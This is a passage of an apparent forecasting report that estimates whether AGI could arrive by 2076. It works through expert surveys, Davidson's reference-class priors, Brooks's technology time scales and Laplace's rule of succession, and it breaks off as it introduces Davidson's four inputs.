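# Estimating whether a distant-seeming AI capability could arrive within a human lifetime

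## The question: what must arrive, by when, and what counts as dismissing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Building it has been a central aim of artificial intelligence research since the field began, by most accounts at Dartmouth in 1956. For most of that time, researchers have argued about when it will be built, and some have argued about whether it can be. Answers range from "it is here" to "never", and governments and investors already act on one or another of them.

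For years specialists leaned towards the far end of that range. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked 200 AI researchers and 101 roboticists when a computer would be able to do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among roboticists. For a 90% chance, they were 2109 and 2118. Walsh also describes Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll of 80 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about "superintelligence", an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None expected it within ten years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never". Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, and "more than 25 years" covers both 2045 and the year 3000, so the poll is better evidence of the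 fellows' general attitude than of the dates they expected.

Deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, then advanced faster than most of these people had expected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 respondents also expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved one of those problems, the Riemann Hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports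 that independent mathematicians then ran the 17-million-line proof through several checking programs and confirmed every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one week earlier, forecasters still expected the proof in 2035. A human mathematician took part, so the result only loosely matches the survey item, and one capability arriving early doesn't establish when all the others will arrive.

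A forecaster in late 2026 has to make a numerical estimate from a long record of expert caution and a short record of surprises.

### Priors, base rates and odds

The probability that AGI will arrive by a given date is a degree of belief, because nobody can run the next half-century a thousand times and count the runs in which AGI appears. Tom Davidson, who built a model of AGI arrival for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, writes in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) that his probabilities "represent reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Degrees of belief still have to follow the rules of probability.

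An engineer wants to know whether a new kind of battery will reach the market within twenty years. She finds twenty earlier battery designs that had reached about the same stage, and two of them got to market within twenty years. The twenty designs are her *reference class*, the group of past cases she uses to calculate a frequency. That frequency, two in twenty or 10%, is the *base rate*. If she adopts 10% as her probability before looking at anything particular to the new battery, it becomes her *prior*. If she stops there and forecasts from comparable cases, without a detailed account of how this one will unfold, she is taking the *outside view*.

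Then the prototype passes a durability test. Suppose that 60% of the designs that go on to succeed pass such a test at this stage, and 20% of those that go on to fail also pass it. The result is three times as probable if the battery will succeed as if it will not, and that three is the *likelihood ratio*. The rule for using it works on odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

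A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by three gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. If the prototype had failed the test, the likelihood ratio would have been 40% divided by 80%, or one half, and the odds would have dropped to 1 to 18, a probability of a little over 5%.

The engineer can use the same rule to work out what evidence would justify dismissing the battery. To get from 10% to 1%, she must move the odds from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 99, which takes evidence eleven times as probable if the battery fails as if it succeeds. One failed durability test is much weaker evidence than that. If she had started at 0.1%, the passed test would have raised her estimate only to about 0.3%. Much of any argument about a distant technology is therefore about the starting probability, and so about the reference class used to set it.

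### What has to arrive

This report uses Davidson's definition of AGI with one change. He wrote "as well as any human", which a strict reader could take to mean the best human alive at each task. The comparison here is instead with a person competent at the task, someone an employer could hire for it.

The words "software" and "cognitive" in the definition exclude physical work, so a system could qualify without being able to install the wiring in a new house, a job that Grace and colleagues' respondents put 17 years away. "Virtually any" allows a few odd exceptions, but it rules out a program that is superb at mathematics and poor at keeping a budget. The cost clause rules out a system that does an accountant's work for ten times an accountant's pay.

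Others define AGI and similar terms differently. Walsh's question concerned *most* professions and a *typical* worker. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, set the bar at doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The most demanding common definition is that of *high-level machine intelligence*, the term used in Grace and colleagues' surveys. It requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification. This includes manual work,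 whereas AGI as defined here only requires machines to do virtually any mental task as well as humans. Machines that met the definition of high-level machine intelligence would therefore also qualify as AGI, so a consistent forecaster should never give AGI the later date.

Definitions of this kind describe what a machine can do. A second source of confusion is the delay between a machine being able to do something and machines doing it widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three events: a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; firms have built the capability into widely used products and workflows; and the capability measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. The gaps between these events can be long.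 After American factories began to adopt electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. They can also be short, since software spreads over existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch. Sarma and colleagues observe that someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right.

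The first of these is the event that matters here. AGI has arrived once the software exists at the required cost, even if only one laboratory has it and no firm has dismissed anyone because of it. This threshold is easier to reach than an economic transformation, so anyone who uses "AGI" to mean the transformation should expect to give a lower probability.

Wording can change a forecast a lot even when the event hardly changes. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked one question about tasks ("high-level machine intelligence") and another about occupations ("full automation of labour"). They defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast reached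 50% in 2047 for tasks (1,714 respondents) and 69 years later, in 2116, for occupations (774 respondents). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, also reports a much later forecast for full automation than for high-level machine intelligence, with a 50% chance of full automation within 122 years.

Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by deployment, describing the occupations question as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, which is one of several explanations that Grace and colleagues consider. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the occupations question had first thought about particular jobs, such as truck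 driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made automating all occupations seem harder. Grace and colleagues say that they do not know which explanation is right.

The gap matters for a forecast about 2076 because 2076 lies between the two dates. AI researchers put the probability of the event happening by then above 50% under one wording and below 50% under the other, but even the lower figure was well above zero.

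### The running question, and why it is still open

The question for the rest of this report is the probability that software will exist by the end of 2076 that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker NVIDIA, declared that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither offered a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Huang had already announced in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Business Standard notes that OpenAI itself made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials.

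The most frequently cited evidence for the claim comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which a system must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% through a minimal interface that is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's features for carrying its reasoning from one move to the next. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, calls the result a major milestone but adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the environments are closed and deterministic and most of the world's work is neither. ARC Prize also defines AGI differently, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human can, so even if it had called Astra AGI, that would not have answered the running question.

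The cost clause is another obstacle. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, so the same money would have bought more than a thousand human attempts. Unless the test set contains roughly a thousand games, Astra cost more than human players would have.

Astra looks weaker still on tests closer to ordinary work. Business Standard reports that it scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of multi-step business workflows. These figures do not measure the distance to AGI without human scores on the same tests, but a system that fails more than half the workflows in a test is hard to describe as able to do virtually any cognitive task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below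 its predecessor's standing on workplace tasks from 44 occupations. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

The Riemann proof restarted the quarrel in November, this time over superintelligence. Elon Musk said that it had arrived, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no fully self-driving car and no robot to match an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces the exchange. LeCun's examples are largely physical, so they count more against Musk's claim than against a claim of AGI as defined here. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also believes that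 superintelligence is arriving, but he grants in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* that fields other than mathematics require domain knowledge, context and know-how on top of raw intelligence. His concession is more relevant to AGI because "virtually any cognitive task" includes those fields.

So the question counts as open, but the claims about Astra still affect the forecast. If they are true under the running definition, the probability of AGI by 2076 is 100%, so anyone who gives them even a one-in-fifty chance of being true must give AGI by 2076 a probability of at least 2%.

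### Fifty years, one year at a time

"Within a lifetime" is too vague to forecast, since a person could have eighty years left or five. A forecast needs a fixed date, such as the end of 2076, which is fifty years from the end of 2026 and when a person who is thirty today would be eighty. Fixing the date also exposes the easy mistake of judging the chance over fifty years by how unlikely the capability seems in any one year.

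Call the annual chance *h*: the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The probability that it fails to arrive in that year is 1 − *h*. For it to stay away for fifty years it must fail to arrive fifty times running, which has probability (1 − *h*)^50. The probability that it arrives at some point in the period is whatever remains:

chance within fifty years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^50

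| Annual chance | Chance within fifty years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 50 (2%) | 64% |
| 1 in 100 (1%) | 39% |
| 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) | 4.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) | 1.0% |

An annual chance of one in a thousand, which feels like "never", comes to about one in twenty over fifty years. For the fifty-year chance to be below 1%, the annual chance has to stay below about 1 in 5,000. At that constant rate, the average wait for AGI would be about 5,000 years, roughly the time since the invention of writing.

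The real annual chance will not be constant. It may rise as investment grows or fall if research stalls, so each year contributes its own factor to the product. If any one of the fifty years has a 1% chance, the total is at least 1%, however low the chances in the other forty-nine.

Nobody knows what *h* is, and this uncertainty also raises the probability that AGI will arrive. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that AGI is so hard that the annual chance is 1 in 100,000, but allows a 10% chance that it is easier, with an annual chance of 1 in 200. Over fifty years, the first possibility gives about 0.05% and the second about 22%. Weighted by his confidence in each, the total is 2.3%, nearly all of it from the view he thinks is probably wrong. To go below 1%, he needs both a low estimate and very little doubt about it.

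### Four statements that sound alike

People who are unimpressed by talk of AGI tend to say that it is not coming soon, that it probably will not come in their lifetime, that nobody can say when it will come, or that the chance is negligible. People treat these claims as one opinion in conversation, but they imply very different probabilities.

"Not soon" is a claim about the next few years. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, it has about a 5% chance of arriving within five years, so someone who accepts the 1% estimate can say "not soon" with 95% confidence. But the same estimate implies a 39% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2076.

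"Probably not in my lifetime" means a probability below one half. For someone who lives until 2076, that could be a 45% chance of arrival by then or a 3% chance, which would justify very different preparations. The phrase is also a stronger claim than experts were making a decade ago. Walsh reported in 2017 that the specialists he surveyed were much more cautious than the public, yet their median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 and 2065, both before 2076.

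"I cannot say when" is often the most honest of the four, but people often misuse it by then planning as though the date were infinitely far off. A person who has no idea whether the work will take twenty years or five hundred cannot also be more than 99% sure that it will take over fifty. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, suggests starting with much the same attitude, staying somewhat agnostic before studying the details about whether the task is the kind that takes decades or the kind that takes millennia.

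The fourth statement, "the chance is negligible", is the only one that counts as a dismissal from here on. Negligible means below 1% over the whole period. The 1% threshold is a convention, but the word needs some threshold to be testable. A forecaster who works through the evidence and arrives at 4% has given AGI a low probability without dismissing it. One who says 0.5% has dismissed it, and may be right to, but must defend odds of about 200 to 1 against, an annual chance near 1 in 10,000, and hardly any allowance for being wrong about how hard the problem is.

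Most dismissals express a feeling that the idea is too wild to take seriously, without giving a probability. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, calls this a very reasonable first reaction and says it was his own. He proposes asking what the feeling is based on. When a founder says her start-up will be the next Google, listeners doubt her because of a reference class, the enormous number of start-ups that never came close. That class gives them a prior, which the founder can try to shift by showing what sets her company apart. A dismissal of AGI similarly needs either a group of comparable past efforts of which fewer than one in a hundred succeeded within fifty years, or a higher base rate and evidence strong enough to lower the probability below one in a hundred.

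## Choosing the technologies to compare with

Nobody has built AGI, so a forecaster cannot count how often it has appeared. The battery engineer had the same problem with her untried design, and she counted other batteries instead. It is less obvious which technologies to count for AGI. AGI is a long-standing goal of a scientific field and an invention that could change most people's work, and it may also turn out to be a puzzle that can be solved by one deep idea. Each description suggests a different set of technologies to compare it with, and each set has a different rate of success.

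Davidson uses four reference classes rather than choosing between these descriptions. Some favour high probabilities and others low ones. From each he estimates the *first-trial probability*, the chance that AGI would arrive in the first year of serious effort, which he dates to 1956. This probability is easier to interpret as a waiting time. In his model, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 means believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within about 300 years, and 1 in 3,000 means an even chance within about 3,000 years.

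### What research fields have managed before

He gives most weight to the class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is explicitly trying to build. A technology counts as feasible if a large share of experts think it is possible eventually and a reasonable share think it is possible within a few decades. His supplement on this class, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists ten achievements.

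| Achievement | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Nuclear power, from before the discovery of the strong force | 1930 | 1951 | 21 |
| Periodic table, from Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| How DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| Most of today's classes of antibiotics | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
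| Flight, up to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| First general-purpose digital computer to three billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| First solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| First commercial steam engine to 80% of American power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

By his calculation these took 78 years on average. If AGI were a typical member of the class, its first-trial probability would lie between 1/100 and 1/50, and he keeps 1/50 as an optimistic estimate. He then gives reasons for a lower one. AGI may be more ambitious than anything in the table, and it may come as thousands of specialised systems that depend on several separate breakthroughs. A field that sets its goal in advance may also do worse than one that explores freely. The table also includes only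 successes, and he divides by three for that alone. He ends with a conservative estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in the field's first hundred years. He considers anything below 1/3,000 overconfident, because it would give a serious field only about a 3% chance of reaching one of its central aims in a century.

Correcting another flaw in the table would raise the estimate. The entries for computers, solar panels, electrification and steam start from a technology that already worked in some form and end when it was in wide use. Those four took about 109 years on average, while the other six took about 57. AGI as defined here arrives when the software exists, so the other six are better comparisons.

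### Three weaker comparisons

AGI could take over nearly all mental work, so it also belongs with the technological developments that transformed work and society. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the project, Davidson names the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution as good candidates. Two such developments in the last 10,000 years give an annual rate of 1 in 5,000. Over fifty years that comes to 1%, the threshold for a negligible probability, so a sceptic could reasonably use this class to support dismissing AGI.

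Davidson adjusts the count by assuming that a transformation is more likely in years of faster technological progress, and progress was far faster in the twentieth century than in the Bronze Age. This raises the rate nearly fortyfold, to 1 in 130. He treats that figure as a ceiling for AGI, because AGI is only one of the transformations that might come. The assumption is hard to reject outright, since a flat rate implies that the Industrial Revolution was as likely to begin in 3000 BC as in 1760. But two cases cannot show how large the adjustment should be, and Davidson calls the class only somewhat informative.

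Another reference class, ambitious technologies that scientists are currently pursuing, serves mainly to check the method. If AGI gets a decent probability because a field is working on it, the same reasoning must apply to the other technologies in this class, and the total number of expected successes could become implausibly high. A reader's comment on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggests candidates such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends lives faster than people age. Davidson supposes that in 2020 scientists were pursuing ten technologies that could transform society. He puts the expected number of successes in a decade below 0.5, which implies an average annual chance below about 1 in 200 for each technology. From this he caps the first-trial probability at 1/100, or at 1/300 if he expects fewer than 0.25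 successes. The cap for the first year can be higher than the current annual chance because years of failure lower the chance. He places very little weight on the exact numbers.

Davidson trusts the class of notable mathematical conjectures least, but it has the best data. It is relevant if building AGI depends on a single deep insight. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that the share of conjectures still unsolved halves every 117 years, so each one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. The sample consists of conjectures that people remember, and they may remember solved ones better than unsolved ones, or hard ones better than easy ones. More fundamentally, Davidson doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building AGI.

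That rate also comes from a period when mathematicians worked without much help from machines. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further mathematical advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, says that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". The old rate may still be a fair guide to what someone should have believed in 1956, but it is probably too low for conjectures open today.

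### How Davidson arrives at 1 in 300

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Davidson's trust in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals of a serious research field | Above 1/3,000; conservatively 1/300; optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| Past transformations of work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
| Transformative technologies now pursued | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

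Davidson weighs these together without a formula and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. If he had to pick one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". Over the first fifty years of effort, 1/1,000 implies a 5% chance of AGI, 1/300 implies 14% and 1/100 implies about a third. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. A factor of three either way from 1/300 covers nearly his whole range.

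The judgement matters a great deal to the final forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, warns that the choice of classes makes a very big difference to the conclusions. (The guide also gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip: 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

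Some readers think the method goes wrong before it reaches the choice of reference classes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking* doubted that a "first trial" at AGI is a clear enough event to have a probability, and called the result useless. Davidson shows in an appendix that a forecaster can drop the talk of trials and read the same numbers as a belief about how many years AGI will take in total. In the forum discussion *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a reader made the subtler objection that the method counts the same failure twice. People know AGI is highly ambitious because nobody managed to build it in 65 years, the reader argued, yet the method lowers the starting figure for ambition and then lowers it again for those 65 years. This objection has some merit, and if it is right, the starting figure should be higher. But the long waits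 in Davidson's table come from physics, chemistry and engineering, so they are evidence, independent of AI's history, that ambitious goals take decades.

### Brooks's four time scales

Sceptics often prefer to compare AI with technologies that took a long time to matter. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, distinguishes hype, which can take an idea from obscurity to bus advertisements in a year, from three slower processes. Brooks estimates that a new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread. Bell Labs began developing Unix in 1969, programmers began a free version in 1991 that became Linux, and Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Hardware takes even longer. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving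 car on a German motorway in 1987, and Waymo, the clear leader in the United States, now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. Reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale.

Most of this is about what happens after a capability exists. A company that won't reorganise its business around new software can delay the effects of AGI, but not its arrival. Brooks's figures of twenty and fifty years are therefore good reasons to doubt that AI will have remade the economy by 2040, but they have little bearing on whether AGI will exist by 2076. Slow adoption could still hold back research indirectly, by leaving AI companies with less money to spend on it.

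Brooks's figure for research does bear on the question. He traces the history of language models from a mathematical model of the neuron in 1943, through the version that became dominant in 1960, to the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 and the language models of a decade later. He counts sixty years of research, during which people declared the approach dead many times. If AGI depends on an idea that nobody has yet had, and someone has it tomorrow, Brooks's usual ten to twenty years would bring a solid demonstration between 2036 and 2046. Another sixty years of research would end in 2086, ten years too late. If the idea already exists in neglected form, as neural networks did for decades, part of the wait is over. A forecaster who takes the sixty-year case as typical can defend a probability below one half. To defend one below 1%, the forecaster would have to assume a typical wait far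 longer than any that Brooks describes for research.

Brooks makes a more damaging comparison with technologies that people expected to change everything, including the metaverse, blockchain, molecular nanomachines, IBM's Watson, and the Hyperloop (the Hyperloop companies have all shut down). He writes that such expectations very rarely come true, but he doesn't give a rate, and his list mixes products that a few firms promoted for a few years with aims that scientists pursued for much longer. Expert systems, which are also on the list, should still worry a believer in AGI. These programs were meant to capture everything that human specialists know. They came out of AI research itself, and their promoters also promised that companies could lay off their workers.

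A reader suggested to Brooks that the cycles might be getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of twenty to fifty. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that everyone in his examples had made it. Doubting such claims is a good habit that protects against sales pitches, but a rule that rejected all of them would also have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. It therefore matters whether anyone can give independent reasons to think the present is unusual.

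### Whether this century is too special to believe in

Karnofsky tries to give such reasons, and he begins with the case against his own claim. He thinks there is a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there are 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important, so the starting probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks possible, the starting probability is below 1 in 10 million. By the odds rule, moving from 1 in 100,000 to 15% requires evidence that is nearly 18,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

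He replies that nobody should treat this century as a random draw. For most of human existence there were few people and hardly any compounding technological progress, and civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. He finds it reasonable to give humanity a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, or about 1 in 1,000 per century. He concedes that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. To narrow the gap, he adds that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that growth at the current rate cannot continue for more than another eighty centuries or so. People alive today also live within a century of the first programmable electronic computers.

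These facts make the present unusual, but they don't single out this century as much as his argument requires. The limit on growth identifies a period of eighty centuries. If the great change were equally likely to happen in any of them, the chance of it happening in this one would be about 1 in 80, and raising that to 15% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 14. The short history of computing supports his case only for someone who already expects AI to cause the change. Davidson's model also relies on that history, so a forecaster who uses both arguments risks counting it twice.

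The economic record is also ambiguous. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI Karnofsky has in mind, which could automate the work behind scientific progress, might push growth to 100% a year or more. He admits this makes him sceptical of any such change by 2036. Over a much longer period, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and he cites *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which projects that it will become explosive between 2043 and 2065. He also cites *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which treats both explosive growth and stagnation as plausible. Both analyses come from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run and which also produced Davidson's model, so they are not independent support.

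A forecast of AGI by 2076 does not depend on winning this argument. Karnofsky's claim has three steps: a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100, then at least a one-half chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events, then at least a one-half chance that whatever replaces them can build a galaxy-wide civilisation. The tiny starting probability applies to all three steps together. Someone could put the chance that this is the most important century at one in a million and still give AGI an even chance by 2076, as long as they expected it to matter about as much as electricity did. An objector who finds the consequences incredible must also argue that AGI would bring them about before this becomes a reason to doubt AGI itself.

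### Using several classes without fooling oneself

The easiest mistake is to pick the class that gives the answer one already wanted. If the annual chance stays constant, Davidson's optimistic 1 in 50 gives a 64% chance over fifty years, while the unadjusted 1 in 5,000 for past transformations gives 1%, so a forecaster free to choose between them can support enthusiasm or dismissal. One safeguard is to state what the class has in common with the event before looking up the class's rate. Davidson points out that past transformations would be the wrong class for forecasting a grandmaster-strength chess program, and that the goals of research fields are a better guide to AGI than to superintelligence. By the same test, past transformations are better suited to forecasting an economic upheaval than to forecasting software in a laboratory.

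The bias in lists of successes is harder to correct, because failed projects leave fewer traces. Davidson's division by three is a guess, but his table lets us estimate roughly how many failures would have to be missing for the true success rate to be very low. Five of the ten achievements took more than seventy years, which is how long AI researchers have already been trying. Three of those five were complete within 120 years, the age the field will reach in 2076. Three in five is far too optimistic, because the table leaves out failures. But for the share to fall below one in a hundred, the table would have to omit nearly 300 equally serious efforts that were still unsuccessful after 120 years. A sceptic who relies on forgotten failures should be able to name many of them.

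A class can also be so broad that its success rate is uninformative. One example is "things that nobody has done yet". Davidson notes that a rule based only on the absence of past success gives the same forecast for AGI as for a ladder to the moon or for touching a goat. His reviewers' suggestions included a class of wildly difficult ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead cheaply into gold and flying to the moon. People flew to the moon within seventy years of the first aeroplanes, while no serious field is working on teleporting people, so an average over the whole class would describe neither.

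Davidson recommends listing several classes that share different features with the event, estimating a rate for each, weighting the rates by how relevant each class seems, and combining them. A sceptic might give half his weight to the unadjusted transformations at 1 in 5,000, a fifth to the bottom of Davidson's range at 1 in 1,000, and the remaining 30% to the central value of 1 in 300. Treated as constant annual chances, these come to 1%, 5% and 15% over fifty years, before any allowance for the seventy years of failure, and their weighted average is 6%. Forecasters should report the separate estimates along with the average, because a reader who sees only the 6% cannot tell how much of it comes from the weights. Since the sceptic's lowest rate already gives 1%, he can get the average below 1% only by finding a class with a still lower rate and giving the others almost no weight.

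## Turning seventy years without success into a probability

The sceptic's 6% did not account for seventy years of failure. How much this record should lower a forecast depends mostly on how long the forecaster originally expected the work to take, though many people think the record is reason enough to dismiss the idea of AGI.

### Why the answer isn't zero

The obvious way to turn a record into a probability is to divide successes by attempts. If each year of research counts as one attempt, AI will have had seventy attempts and no successes by the end of 2026. That gives a probability of zero for 2027 and every year after it.

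The same division would have given zero in 1957, after a single failed year, and zero for powered flight just before the Wright brothers first flew. Every technology that does not yet exist has no past successes, so this method can never predict an invention. It also fails for unbroken success, where it gives a probability of one. As Davidson points out, someone who has seen the sun rise three times, and knows nothing else about it, can't be certain that it will rise a fourth time.

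The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the sunrise to introduce a better method, his *rule of succession*. He assumed that the event has a fixed but unknown chance *p* of happening at each trial, and that before the first trial every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each trial then shifts belief towards the values of *p* that fit the result.

*Laplace's Rule of Succession*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, derives the rule using billiard balls instead of the usual calculus. A marker ball rolls across a table and is equally likely to stop anywhere. Its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the table's width, is *p*. Another ball then rolls in the same way for each year of AI research. If it stops to the left of the marker, which has probability *p*, AGI arrived that year. After seventy years without AGI, all seventy balls lie to the right of the marker. The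 next ball can stop in any of 72 gaps, with one to the left of the marker, 70 between neighbouring balls and one at the far right. Every left-to-right order of the balls is equally likely, so the next ball has a 1 in 72 chance of landing to the left of the marker, which would mean AGI arrives that year.

In general, after *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success at the next trial is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

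This is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The imaginary success keeps the estimate above zero.

The chance that AGI doesn't arrive within fifty years is the product of the chances that it fails to arrive in each year, if it hasn't arrived before then. Those chances are 71/72 for 2027, 72/73 for 2028, and so on up to 120/121 for 2076. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 71/121, or 59%. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI a 41% chance of arriving by the end of 2076.

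### Two faults in Laplace's rule

The LessWrong page warns that the rule is suitable only if you have no reason to favour one value of *p* over another. Laplace used five thousand years of sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, which is far too low for anyone who knows why it rises.

The same assumption of ignorance makes Laplace's rule far too optimistic about AGI. The rule gives the first trial a one-half probability of success, so the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 should have been 50% confident of AGI within a year and 91% confident of it within ten years. They knew enough to reject those figures, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The error also affects today's estimate. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far, but a sensible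 person already had other reasons for doubt in 1956.

The other fault is that the answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. Byron treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. They have seen the same evidence but, without noticing, started from different beliefs. Before any data, Ada's method gave a 50% chance of an earthquake in a decade and Byron's gave 91%. Davidson likewise finds that the initial probability of success in AI's first ten years is 83% with two-year trials, 91% with one-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

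Sevilla and Erdil's repair is to cut time into ever smaller pieces and see where the answer settles. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years becomes

1 / (1 + *t*/*T*)

The result is now the same whether time is measured in years, months or minutes. For AGI, *T* is 70 years and *t* is 50 years, so the chance of arrival by 2076 is 42%.

Laplace's original rule gave almost the same figure, because seventy years of evidence have removed most of the disagreement over units. Counting in decades would still give 38%. The repair matters much more when the record is short, as it was for the seismologists.

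Sevilla and Erdil's rule does not correct the optimism. They say that it still includes an imaginary success and will do badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. The formula also implies that anything which has not happened for *T* years has an even chance of happening within the next *T* years. Davidson illustrates the problem with someone who sees a month-old building and guesses that it will stand for another month. The guess ignores the fact that most buildings last much longer than a month. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, a short forum post, proposes giving the first period a lower probability, chosen from comparable cases or common sense.

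### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's machinery and lets the forecaster set four things that Laplace fixed.

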